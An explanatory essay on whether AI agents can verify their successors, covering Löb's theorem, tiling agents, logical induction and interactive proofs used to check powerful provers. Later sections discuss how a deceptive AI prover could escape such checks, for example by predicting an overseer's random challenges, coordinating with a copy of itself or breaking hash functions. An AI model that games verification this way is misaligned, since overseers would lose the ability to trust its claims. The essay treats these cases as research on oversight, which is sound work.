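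The agent in the model has a theory *T*, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. *T* might contain Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and a description of the agent's surroundings. A computer can check any proof in *T*. The agent takes an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is acceptable.

Suppose the travel agent works like this, and a booking is acceptable if it gets the traveller to her meeting on time. An engineer offers it a replacement that uses the same theory and the same rule but searches a thousand times faster. The agent should presumably say yes, but it needs a proof:

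1. Switching on the replacement is an action, so *T* must prove that it is acceptable. That means proving that every booking the replacement makes will be acceptable.
2. The agent can't list those bookings. But it can read the replacement's code and prove that the replacement books *b* only after finding a proof in *T* that *b* is acceptable.
3. So the agent can prove that if the replacement books *b*, then *T* proves that *b* is acceptable.
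4. To conclude that *b* really is acceptable, the agent needs *T* to prove, for every *b*, that if *T* proves *b* acceptable, then *b* is acceptable.

*T* can't prove the last step unless *T* is inconsistent, even though the agent already acts on whatever *T* proves.

### Löb's theorem

A proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can encode it as a number. A theory about numbers can therefore express statements about its own proofs. If □*p* means "*T* proves *p*", the agent needs *T* to prove □*p* → *p*, which means "if *T* proves *p*, then *p* is true".

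Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is that *T* proves □*p* → *p* only if *T* also proves *p*. In symbols,

□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*.

If a theory can prove that a statement is true whenever the theory proves it, then the theory can already prove that statement. This applies to any theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list.

The simplest case is when *p* is "0 = 1". To prove that 0 = 1 if *T* proves it, *T* would have to prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so that it contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove that it is free of contradiction only if it isn't. The same theorem gives a short proof of Löb's theorem for every *p*:

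1. Suppose *T* proves □*p* → *p*.
2. Make a new theory, *T\**, by adding the axiom "*p* is false" to *T*.
3. *T\** proves that *T* doesn't prove *p*, because if *T* did, *p* would be true.
4. If *T* doesn't prove *p*, then adding "*p* is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. So *T\** proves that *T\** is free of contradiction.
5. By Gödel's theorem, *T\** therefore contains a contradiction.
6. Since adding "*p* is false" to *T* leads to a contradiction, *T* proves *p*.

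For the travel agent, *p* is "booking *b* is acceptable". The agent can vouch for the replacement's proofs about *b* only if it can already prove that *b* is acceptable. To accept the replacement, it would have to prove this for every booking, including a flight that arrives the day after the traveller's meeting. If *T* is consistent and describes that flight correctly, it cannot prove that the flight is acceptable, so the agent must refuse the replacement. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, would also make the agent refuse an exact copy of itself.

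A successor with a stronger theory is no easier to approve. If the successor's theory proves everything that *T* proves, and *T* can show this, then vouching for that theory would also mean vouching for *T*.

### A chain of three successors

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let *T*₀ be the theory described above, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that every action *T*₀ proves acceptable is acceptable. *T*₂ adds the same kind of axiom about *T*₁, and *T*₃ adds one about *T*₂. Each added axiom covers only proofs in a weaker theory, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this.

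Suppose agent A starts with *T*₃, and each successor is a thousand times faster than the agent that built it:

| Agent | Speed compared with A | Theory | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | *T*₃ | B |
| B | 1,000 | *T*₂ | C |
| C | 1,000,000 | *T*₁ | D |
| D | 1,000,000,000 | *T*₀ | None that acts on proofs in *T*₀ or a stronger theory |

A reads B's code and proves that B acts only when *T*₂ proves an action acceptable. Using the extra axiom in *T*₃, A can then conclude that everything B does will be acceptable. That includes building C, so A doesn't have to examine C or D separately. B approves C in the same way, using *T*₂, and C approves D using *T*₁. D is a billion times faster than A but can't approve even a copy of itself.

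Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand successors, but somebody has to choose the number in advance. Later agents gradually lose the ability to approve successors, though they can still book flights almost as well, because the extra axioms hardly matter for that.

The obstacle therefore depends on the strength of the successor's theory, not on its speed or skill. Someone who accepts set theory, which is much stronger than Peano arithmetic, can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves a false statement about numbers. If she also trusts D's description of the airlines, she can approve D, even though D is vastly faster than her and finds itineraries she would never think of. She also has reasons to trust arithmetic that aren't proofs, such as centuries of use without a known contradiction, while the agent in the model may act only on proofs.

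The obstacle arises only because the successor acts on whatever its theory proves. If a replacement's code discarded every fare above 500 euros, the agent could verify that limit without trusting any theory the replacement uses.

### Proving less, or allowing less

An agent can keep the same theory for every successor by proving less about them. In the comments on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a reader suggested checking only that the successor acts on proofs of safety in *T* and builds only successors with the same restriction. The reader noted that this might prevent every agent in the chain from improving its logic. The check also establishes only that the successor will have proofs, which guarantee safety only if *T* is right.

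In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) takes a related approach. The agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving safety directly. He notes that someone suggested this 13 years earlier. An outsider who is confident in *T* can infer "it will be safe" from "there will be a proof", but by Löb's theorem the agent can't in general make that inference within *T*.

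Letting every agent assume that the next one is trustworthy would be dangerous. Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button eventually. Each agent could reason that it can leave the button alone, because its successor will either press it or build another agent that will. If they all reason this way, none of them ever presses the button. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

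Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three assumptions that, together with sentences that refer to themselves, lead to Löb's theorem. In terms of belief, they are:

- if something is a theorem, the agent believes it;
- if the agent believes *p* and believes that *p* implies *q*, it believes *q*;
- if the agent believes *p*, it believes that it believes *p*.

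The paper argues that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that run into the obstacle. It offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. Löb's theorem is proved from three assumptions that all look reasonable for a careful reasoner, and a logic that avoids the obstacle has to give up at least part of them.

A designer could also limit what the successor may do. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers forbidding the successor from taking any action except helping to prove theorems. If the successor provides a complete proof, the original agent can check each line and doesn't have to trust the successor's theory in general. But the original agent has to make every decision itself, including those that a faster successor could have made in time.

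### Improvements that a proof requirement rejects

In the online discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, someone proposed accepting a modification only if it comes with a proof of safety. They admitted that this would exclude some safe modifications that nobody can prove safe, but didn't think this was a serious restriction. The reply was that MIRI's work starts from this strategy, and that the Löbian obstacle is a different problem. The travel agent example shows the difference, because the agent refuses a replacement that isn't unusual in any way.

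*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the drawback that the proposer was willing to accept. It considers a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed update to a program. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0. Someone can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no better than the current program or rejects one that is better. The candidate's output depends on the gate's verdict about it, just as the contrary travel agent does the opposite of any prediction it hears.

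A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound. But Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many real improvements. Proving that an update is better requires proving that the old program scores 0. If it scores 0 because it runs forever, there may be no proof of that.

The gate could instead run each candidate for a fixed number of steps. The self-referring candidate then fails, because running the gate inside itself takes longer than the limit. But Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can pass this gate while making the program worse. In a small version of their example, a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the limit, so the gate gives it 0. Each update makes the program fast enough to finish one task within the limit but unable to do another. After five updates, the gate's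 score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only five tasks, even with unlimited time. The decline involves no deception. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks.

### Probabilities for logical claims

Löb's theorem is about proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be able to believe that its successor's conclusions are very likely true, even if it can't prove that they are. Armstrong didn't show that such an agent would approve its successors.

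The agent would need probabilities for mathematical claims it hasn't had time to settle. Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so it gives the claim that the billionth digit of π is 7 a probability of either 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) offers an alternative, in which a claim's probability is the price of a ticket that pays one euro if the claim is true. The traders are programs with limited computing time, and the main requirement is that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

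For example, suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for tickets on whether each successive digit is 7, but only a tenth of the digits are 7. A very simple trader could sell a ticket every time and make an average of 20 cents on each. To prevent this, the market has to settle on a price near 10 cents until it can calculate the digits in time.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner of this kind, called a logical inductor, comes to trust its own later beliefs. On the assumption that it will give a claim a probability of at least 90 per cent after much more thought, it already gives the claim a probability of about 90 per cent or more. It can do this without knowing what it will conclude, so this is a limited form of Vingean reflection. The trust falls short of certainty, and the guarantee applies only in the long run. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early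 beliefs can be almost anything. Trusting a successor's beliefs also isn't enough to trust its goals, since an agent with excellent beliefs could use them to pursue different goals.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its successor if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the successor. Their agents choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent responds to a situation as it would have wanted to commit to responding before it knew which situation it would face.

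In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy then produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so rewriting is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this few-line proof unsatisfying because an agent that settles every future action in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

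In the earlier version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately. That is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability *p*, pressing red earns 5*p* dollars on average and pressing green earns 10(1 − *p*). It will therefore press red whenever *p* is above two thirds, even though green both times pays more, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

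Demski and colleagues exclude such problems by assumption and then prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the UDT rule, but not what they will be. The proof allows each modification to change only one response. It also assumes that the agent, without knowing which later action will be best, estimates the value of that action at least as highly as it would if it knew. They compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They present their results as mathematical sketches. An agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself might still do so when it is indifferent.

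An unsigned draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the requirement about estimates. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, the agent prefers a modification by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow during the proof. The draft also claims that such errors average out to zero as the agent learns, but only under several further conditions.

In his project description *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. He also explains that an earlier tool, reflective oracles, doesn't help with Vingean reflection because it lets the agent foresee everything its successor will do. These oracles are imaginary devices that let a program look up the output of any computation, including its own. In what appears to be his reply under the post, he writes that he has "lost interest in the Löbian approach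 to tiling", because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions.

Progress since then has been slow. In *Coherent Care*, from February 2026, Demski wrote that he had found it difficult to narrow his ideas down to an achievable next theorem. *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, describes a project that models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other. Demski has worked on the same topic with Anson Berns, using AI systems for much of the mathematics. In *What comes with cheap math?*, he says he has been asking Claude to verify everything in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but is only fairly hopeful that the results are real.

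### Successors without a formal goal

In all these models, the agent has more information than an overseer of a trained network has. The travel agent could prove that its replacement acts only on proofs in *T* because an engineer had written that rule in the code. *T* also contained a definition of an acceptable booking. If the replacement were a trained network, nobody would have written such a rule, and the agent could not complete the second step of its argument, which comes before Löb's theorem becomes relevant.

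In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski acknowledges a similar gap. He can imagine researchers completely solving tiling for logically uncertain agents without learning much about when people can trust an AI system. He expects such results to apply mainly when one AI system trusts another and the system's values are already "entirely pinned down in a strong sense".

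## How a weak verifier can check a powerful prover

*Can an agent use interactive proofs to check the alignment of succesors?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, assumes that somebody has already specified the values. The questioner imagines an agent A that does only things it can prove are good. The questioner had read an argument that A can't build a more powerful agent B, because if A could prove that everything B does will be good, A would be as intelligent as B. The questioner thinks this overlooks interactive proofs. B could propose an action and answer A's questions about it, and A would allow the action only if the answers convinced it that the action was good. Someone replied that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had explored this idea before.

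This avoids the Löbian obstacle in the same way as Weaver's successor, which may only help to prove theorems, and A again has to take part in every decision. Somebody also has to define "good" precisely enough for a proof. The idea depends on how much a weak verifier can check, which is far more than most theorists expected.

### Proof by questioning

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. László Babai independently proposed a version in which the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. The colour-blind woman's game wouldn't work with visible tosses, because a friend who saw her coin could always give the right answer. But according to Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that protocols with public coins can check everything that protocols with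 hidden coins can.

MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) define completeness as accepting a true claim from the honest prover with a probability of at least 2/3, and soundness as accepting a false claim from any prover, however powerful, with a probability of at most 1/3. The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority result. After 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong less than 0.4 per cent of the time.

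Babai explains the difficulty with a fable. King Arthur asks Merlin, a magician with unlimited intelligence whom nobody trusts, to pair 150 knights with 150 ladies who like them. Merlin sees that this is impossible and proves it by pointing out 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies. Arthur then asks him to seat the knights at a round table so that nobody sits next to someone he would fight. This is also impossible, but Merlin has no short proof of it. He could list every seating and point out what is wrong with each, but the number of seatings has more than 250 digits.

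The second problem is the kind of coNP claim for which nobody knows a general way to give short proofs. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) reports that theorists generally believed interactive proofs could establish little more than ordinary short proofs could.

They changed their minds within a month. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that several provers, questioned separately, could prove the value of a permanent. If a table shows who is willing to pair with whom, its permanent is the number of ways everybody can pair off at once. On 13 December, Nisan and three colleagues announced that a single prover was enough, which also solved Merlin's second problem. Babai thinks at least a dozen people then raced to extend the result. Adi Shamir won on 26 December with an e-mail headed "IP=PSPACE".

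### Sum-check with three variables

These proofs rely on a protocol called sum-check, which lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs without adding them up. It is easiest to follow on a small example. Suppose a prover claims that exactly three of the eight ways of making *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ true or false satisfy the formula

(*x*₁ or *x*₂) and *x*₃.

The first step is to turn the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, and "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*. "*a* or *b*" means that *a* and *b* aren't both false, so it becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which equals *a* + *b* − *ab*. The whole formula becomes

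*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃.

The value of *g* is 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for the others, so the sum of *g* over all eight assignments is the number that satisfy the formula. Unlike the formula, *g* is also defined when variables take values other than 0 and 1, such as *x*₁ = 5.

The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic modulo 101, meaning they add or subtract 101 until the result is between 0 and 100. For example, 105 becomes 4 and −23 becomes 78. Because 101 is prime, two different straight lines still meet in at most one point. It is also larger than eight, so two different possible counts can't reduce to the same number.

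In round 1, the prover replaces *x*₁ with a variable *X* and sums *g* over the four combinations of *x*₂ and *x*₃. Both combinations with *x*₃ = 0 give 0. When *x*₃ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 gives *X* and *x*₂ = 1 gives 1, so the prover sends *X* + 1. This is 1 at *X* = 0 and 2 at *X* = 1, so the prover is claiming that one satisfying assignment has *x*₁ false and two have it true. The verifier checks that 1 + 2 = 3. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and evaluates *X* + 1 there, getting 6. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum is 6 when *x*₁ = 5.

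In round 2, the prover leaves *x*₂ open and sends 5 − 4*X*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to the required 6. The verifier draws 7 and gets 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101.

In round 3, the prover sends 78*X*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 78, which add up to 78. The verifier draws 10 and gets 780, which is 73 modulo 101. No variables are left, so the verifier can work out *g*(5, 7, 10) itself. It gets (5 + 7 − 35) × 10 = −230, which is also 73 modulo 101, and accepts the claim.

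### A prover that claims four

Now suppose the prover claims that there are four satisfying assignments. It can't send *X* + 1 in the first round, because 1 + 2 isn't 4. It has to send another line, such as 2*X* + 1. With the same challenges, the conversation might go like this:

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier's check | Challenge | Value the prover must defend | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
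| 1 | 2*X* + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | *X* + 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 7 | 12 | 78 |
| 3 | 12*X* | 0 + 12 = 12 | 10 | 19 | 73 |

The prover passes the check in every round, but each false value forces it to defend another. At the end, the verifier computes *g*(5, 7, 10), gets 73 rather than 19, and rejects the claim.

The prover could have escaped detection if the first challenge had been 0, because the lines 2*X* + 1 and *X* + 1 meet at *X* = 0. Its remaining claim would have been true, and it could have answered honestly from then on. But two different lines meet in at most one point, and the prover has to send its line before it sees the challenge. Its chance of escaping is therefore at most 1/101 in each round and at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent, overall.

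The verifier must be able to choose challenges other than 0 and 1. If it chose only between those two by tossing a coin, the prover could give a false count for *x*₁ = 1 and a true one for *x*₁ = 0, and it would escape whenever the challenge was 0. With three variables, the prover would get three such chances, so the verifier would catch it only one time in eight. With 100 variables, the verifier would catch it about one time in 10³⁰. A line that is wrong at 0 or 1 is wrong almost everywhere else, so a random challenge from a larger range nearly always finds the error.

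A larger prime makes a cheating prover less likely to escape detection. With a prime of 128 binary digits, the prover's chance of escape in the three-variable example is below one in 10³⁷. If a variable appears several times in a formula, the prover may have to send a curve instead of a line, and two different curves of degree *d* can meet in up to *d* points. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound on the prover's chance of escape, which is the sum of the degrees of the variables divided by the number of possible challenges.

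### Why the prover's intelligence doesn't help

The bound of 3/101 comes from a fact about straight lines, so it holds for every strategy a prover could use. However long a prover has planned its answers, it still has to send a line before it sees the challenge. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found the count, whether it is honest or what it wants.

The verifier doesn't become as capable as the prover. It learns how many assignments satisfy this formula, but it would need the prover's help again with the next one. So being able to check B's claims wouldn't make A as intelligent as B.

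The prover's abilities do matter if it can predict the challenges. If it knew that the first one would be 5, it could claim four and send 57*X* + 24. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which sum to 105, or 4. The value at 5 is 309, or 6, which is correct, so the prover could be honest for the rest of the conversation. An AI system with a copy of its overseer's software might be able to predict the software's random numbers, so they should come from a physical source that the system can't observe or influence.

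Soundness also covers only the claim itself. A prover with terrible goals can prove true counts all day, and the proofs will be valid.

### Programs that answer for themselves

Lund and colleagues used their protocol to check untrusted programs. Suppose someone sells you a program that they say computes permanents. Without reading its code, you can ask it for the permanent of a table and then question it as though it were the prover. If it passes, its answer is very probably right, and if it fails, you know it gets some table wrong.

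Babai describes a further step, due to Richard Lipton, that can produce right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a program should multiply its input by a fixed number modulo a large prime, but gives a wrong answer for one secret input *s*. To get the right answer for *s*, you pick a random number *r*, run the program on *s* + *r* and on *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each input on its own is a random number, so the program will almost certainly not be run on *s*. For the permanent of an *n* × *n* table, you need to run the program *n* + 1 times, and it has to be right on all but a fraction 1/*n*² of tables.

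This method works even if the bad input is as hard to find as the secret primes that could trigger a model's misbehaviour. But it relies on an exact algebraic relation between a function's values at different inputs. No such relation connects the best flight for next Tuesday with the best flights for randomly chosen trips.

### From counting to PSPACE

A formula has no satisfying assignment when the count is 0, so sum-check can verify that claim too. Merlin can use the protocol to convince Arthur that no peaceful seating exists. A prover could also use it to show that no input makes a program break a safety rule, if someone can write the rule and the program as a formula.

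The claim that the first player can force a win in the city-naming game is harder, because it alternates between "there is a move" and "for every reply". *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that interactive proofs can handle these claims too. The proof turns "there is" into a sum over 0 and 1, and "for every" into a product.

For example, suppose one player chooses *x* and a second player, who has seen it, chooses *y*. Each choice is 0 or 1, and the second player wins if they differ. The polynomial *x* + *y* − 2*xy* is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Its sum over *y* is 1 for both values of *x*, so the product of these sums is 1. A nonzero result means the second player can always win. If she has to choose first, the product over *x* is 0 for either *y*, and the sum of these products is 0, so she can't force a win.

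Each "for every" can double the degree of the polynomial. After 50 of them the degree could be more than 10¹⁵, and the prover could never finish sending a polynomial that long. Shamir kept the degrees low by repeatedly replacing variables with new copies, so that none passes through more than two "for every" steps.

A single prover can't establish anything beyond PSPACE. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a complexity theory course, explains that a computer can calculate the best prover's chance of success by exploring the tree of conversations one branch at a time. This needs only polynomial memory, so every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE.

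### The honest prover's work

Merlin has unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. In the example with three variables, the prover has to add up four cases in the first round, and with 100 variables it would have to add up 2⁹⁹. A computer that handled 10¹⁸ cases a second would need about 20,000 years, and each extra variable would double that. Some formulas have shortcuts, but no known shortcut works for all of them. The verifier only has to do 100 rounds of simple checks.

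An AI system far more capable than people may therefore be unable to prove a true claim of this kind. The verifier is still safe from false claims, but it can't conclude from a failed proof that the claim is false.

Using the same protocols on easier problems doesn't solve this. According to MIT, if a computation needs *S* units of memory, Shamir's prover needs at least 2^(*S* log *S*) steps, which can be exponentially more than the computation took. A company might run a program for an hour and then need longer than the age of the universe to prove that it had run the program correctly.

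### Doubly-efficient proofs

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) addressed this problem in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, with what they called "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in Harry Potter. In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover does an amount of work at most polynomial in the size of the original computation, and the verifier does far less work than the computation itself requires. A dishonest prover may still have unlimited computing power.

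Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers, where each layer uses the results of the one before. The prover first makes a claim about the output. Sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer before, then the layer before that, until the claim is about the input, which the verifier can check itself. If the circuit has *D* layers and *S* operations and the input has length *n*, the verifier's work is roughly *n* + *D* times a power of log *S*. The circuit also has to be regular enough to have a short description, because the verifier doesn't have time to read the whole circuit.

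The protocol therefore saves the most work when a computation is large but has few layers. To multiply two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the usual way, a computer does a billion multiplications and almost as many additions. But it can do all the multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs, so the circuit has only about 11 layers. The verifier has to read the tables and do a small amount of work for each layer.

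An interactive proof can also save the verifier work on a process that nobody can predict without running it. Computing a million steps of Rule 30 from a single 1 takes about 10¹² cell updates, because the pattern gets wider at every step. The number of layers in the computation grows only with the number of steps. So for a long enough run, someone who has computed the final row can prove it to a verifier who does much less work than computing it would take. This would hold even if Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, because irreducibility limits how fast anyone can find the result, and the prover has already found it.

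If each operation depends on the one before, as in squaring a number a billion times in a row, there are about as many layers as operations, and the verifier saves no work.

Doubly-efficient proofs also cover only feasible computations. If the prover and the verifier both run in polynomial time, together they solve the problem in polynomial time, so these proofs can't help with a problem that is too hard for the prover. They establish that the prover ran a particular program correctly. A company could prove that it had run a certain neural network on the manager's calendar, but the network might still have chosen a bad flight.

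Even that proof is awkward in practice, because sum-check needs exact arithmetic and computers usually round numbers when they run neural networks. Ishai, Kalai and Thaler developed a version for approximate sums. The verifier is more likely to reject the prover's claim when the claim's error is larger relative to the error the verifier tolerates.

The classical results also don't apply to computations that consult an oracle such as human judgement, as Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

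### Several provers

A verifier can check even more if it questions two provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during questioning, much as police interview suspects in separate rooms. Babai, Fortnow and Lund announced in January 1990 that such a pair can prove any claim in NEXPTIME, a class that includes claims whose written proofs may be exponentially long, too long for a verifier working alone to read.

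The second prover keeps the first one consistent. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. In Babai's description of the protocol, the verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover hasn't heard the other questions, so its answer can't depend on them. If the two answers differ, the verifier rejects the claim.

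If the verifier asks the first prover 1,000 questions and one answer differs from what the second prover would say, the verifier has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing. But if this happens in each of 10,000 independent repetitions, the chance that it never notices is about one in 22,000.

The LessWrong questioner also cites MIP* = RE, a theorem published in 2020. It concerns provers who can't send each other messages but share quantum entanglement, which lets them coordinate their answers in ways other provers can't. When a program will eventually stop, they can prove this to a polynomial-time verifier, however long the program runs, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

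As with IP = PSPACE, the drawback of these theorems for AI systems is that the honest provers may need an enormous amount of computing power. The theorems also require the provers to be isolated from each other. They allow two copies of one model to agree on a strategy, which the copies can do without communicating, but the proof is no longer sound if one copy can tell the other which questions it got.

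### Proofs and arguments

The proofs described so far are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, a property Chen and colleagues call statistical soundness. An argument has only computational soundness, meaning that messages that would get a false claim accepted may exist, but finding them should take more computation than any realistic prover can do.

Joe Kilian's argument system works for any NP claim. The prover writes a long proof in a format that lets the verifier detect errors by reading a few random places. It first sends only a short fingerprint of the proof, computed with a hash function. The verifier then picks the places it wants to see and checks the prover's answers against the fingerprint. The system relies on it being infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint, because a prover that could do so could change its answers after hearing the questions.

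In return, the verifier gets much shorter proofs of many more claims. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum later built an argument for any polynomial-time computation, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, even one where each step depends on the last. The verifier sends one message and gets one back, and its work grows only with a power of the logarithm of the computation's running time. Chen and colleagues note that short arguments are already widely used.

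Some arguments need no conversation, because the prover computes each challenge itself by applying a hash function to the messages so far. Anyone can check the finished record later. But this lets a cheating prover make as many attempts as it likes in private. In the example modulo 101, it could try different first lines until the hash gave a lucky challenge, which would take about 100 attempts. With a prime of 128 binary digits, it would need more than 10³⁸ attempts.

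The prover's speed and skill therefore matter again. Cryptographers trust their hash functions mainly because many people have tried to break them and failed. A system better at mathematics than all of those people might find an attack they missed, and it could then make the verifier accept a false claim.

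## Stating a claim about goals so that it can be checked

An interactive proof can establish only an exactly stated claim, such as "This formula has three satisfying assignments." The claim "This travel agent wants what the company intends" is too vague, because it leaves open what counts as wanting something and what the company intends. Anyone who wants a proof has to replace it with a narrower claim, and there are at least five candidates. In the table, *x* is an input, and *V*(*x*) is 1 if the system's output on *x* breaks a stated rule and 0 if it doesn't.

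| Claim | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| No input leads to a forbidden output | *V*(*x*), summed over all inputs, is 0 |
| Violations are rare on a stated distribution *D* | For a random *x* from *D*, *V*(*x*) = 1 with probability at most ε |
| The weights came from a stated training procedure | weights = Train(code, data, random numbers) |
| An internal component represents a stated objective | For every *x* and every objective *v*, setting the component to *v* gives the output that *v* requires |
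| A stated goal best explains the behaviour | No other goal on a stated list predicts the recorded actions better |

### No forbidden outputs

Suppose the manager's rule is that the travel agent must never book an airline that pays a commission unless that airline is the cheapest. A tiny agent might have three input bits. *x*₁ is 1 if the airline pays a commission, *x*₂ is 1 if it is the cheapest, and *x*₃ is 1 if the trip is urgent. The agent books the airline if it pays a commission and either it is the cheapest or the trip is urgent. With the arithmetic used in sum-check, the violations are

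*V* = *x*₁(*x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₂*x*₃)(1 − *x*₂).

*V* equals 1 for only one of the eight inputs, an urgent trip with an airline that pays a commission and isn't the cheapest. The count is 1, so the claim is false. If an engineer removes the exception for urgent trips, the count becomes 0 and the claim is true.

The same method works in principle for a neural network. Its weights and arithmetic are code, so a computer can combine them with a coded rule into one formula that is true exactly when the network's output breaks the rule. For a network with *n* input bits, the claim is that none of the 2ⁿ possible inputs satisfies the formula. This is a coNP statement because one bad input refutes it. Sum-check can verify statements of this kind.

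The developer, an auditor or the AI system itself could act as the prover. But the known method for an honest prover is to add up *V* over effectively all 2ⁿ inputs. An email of 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, so there are roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible emails of that length.

Some networks have enough structure for a shorter proof. Interval bound propagation follows a whole range of inputs through a network. Suppose a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, computes *a* = *x* and *b* = 1 − *x*, and outputs *a* + *b*. The output is always 1. But the method tracks only that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove that the output is at least 0.5. Splitting the range of *x* in half gives bounds of 0.5 to 1.5 for each half, which proves the claim. But halving the range of every input in a network with 100 inputs would produce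 2¹⁰⁰ pieces.

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) tried this method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. The method confirmed that the network did so throughout a region covering 49 per cent of the square, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more. The network was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points, so its output may have been below 0.5 in part of the square.

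Even a complete proof would show only that the agent obeys the rule. The travel agent could obey the commission rule and still email staff calendars to an airline, because no rule forbids that. An agent that never books anything would also obey the commission rule. Nobody can write a rule like "never give harmful advice" as code, because only people can judge whether advice is harmful.

### Rare violations

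If the verifier can draw inputs from *D* and recognise violations, she doesn't need a prover. About 3/ε tests without a violation give her 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most ε.

A prover becomes useful when the claim compares a model with its rivals. Suppose a company buys a model that predicts flight delays, and the seller claims that no model of the same type would do much better. The company can measure its own model's errors on random examples, but it can't test every rival. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff formalised this problem in 2021 as PAC verification. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". If *H* is the class of rivals and err(*h*) is the probability that model *h* is wrong on a random example, the seller has to convince the verifier that

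err(*h*) ≤ min err(*h*′) + ε,

where the minimum is over every *h*′ in *H*. If the best rival is wrong 4 per cent of the time and ε is 2 per cent, a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time passes.

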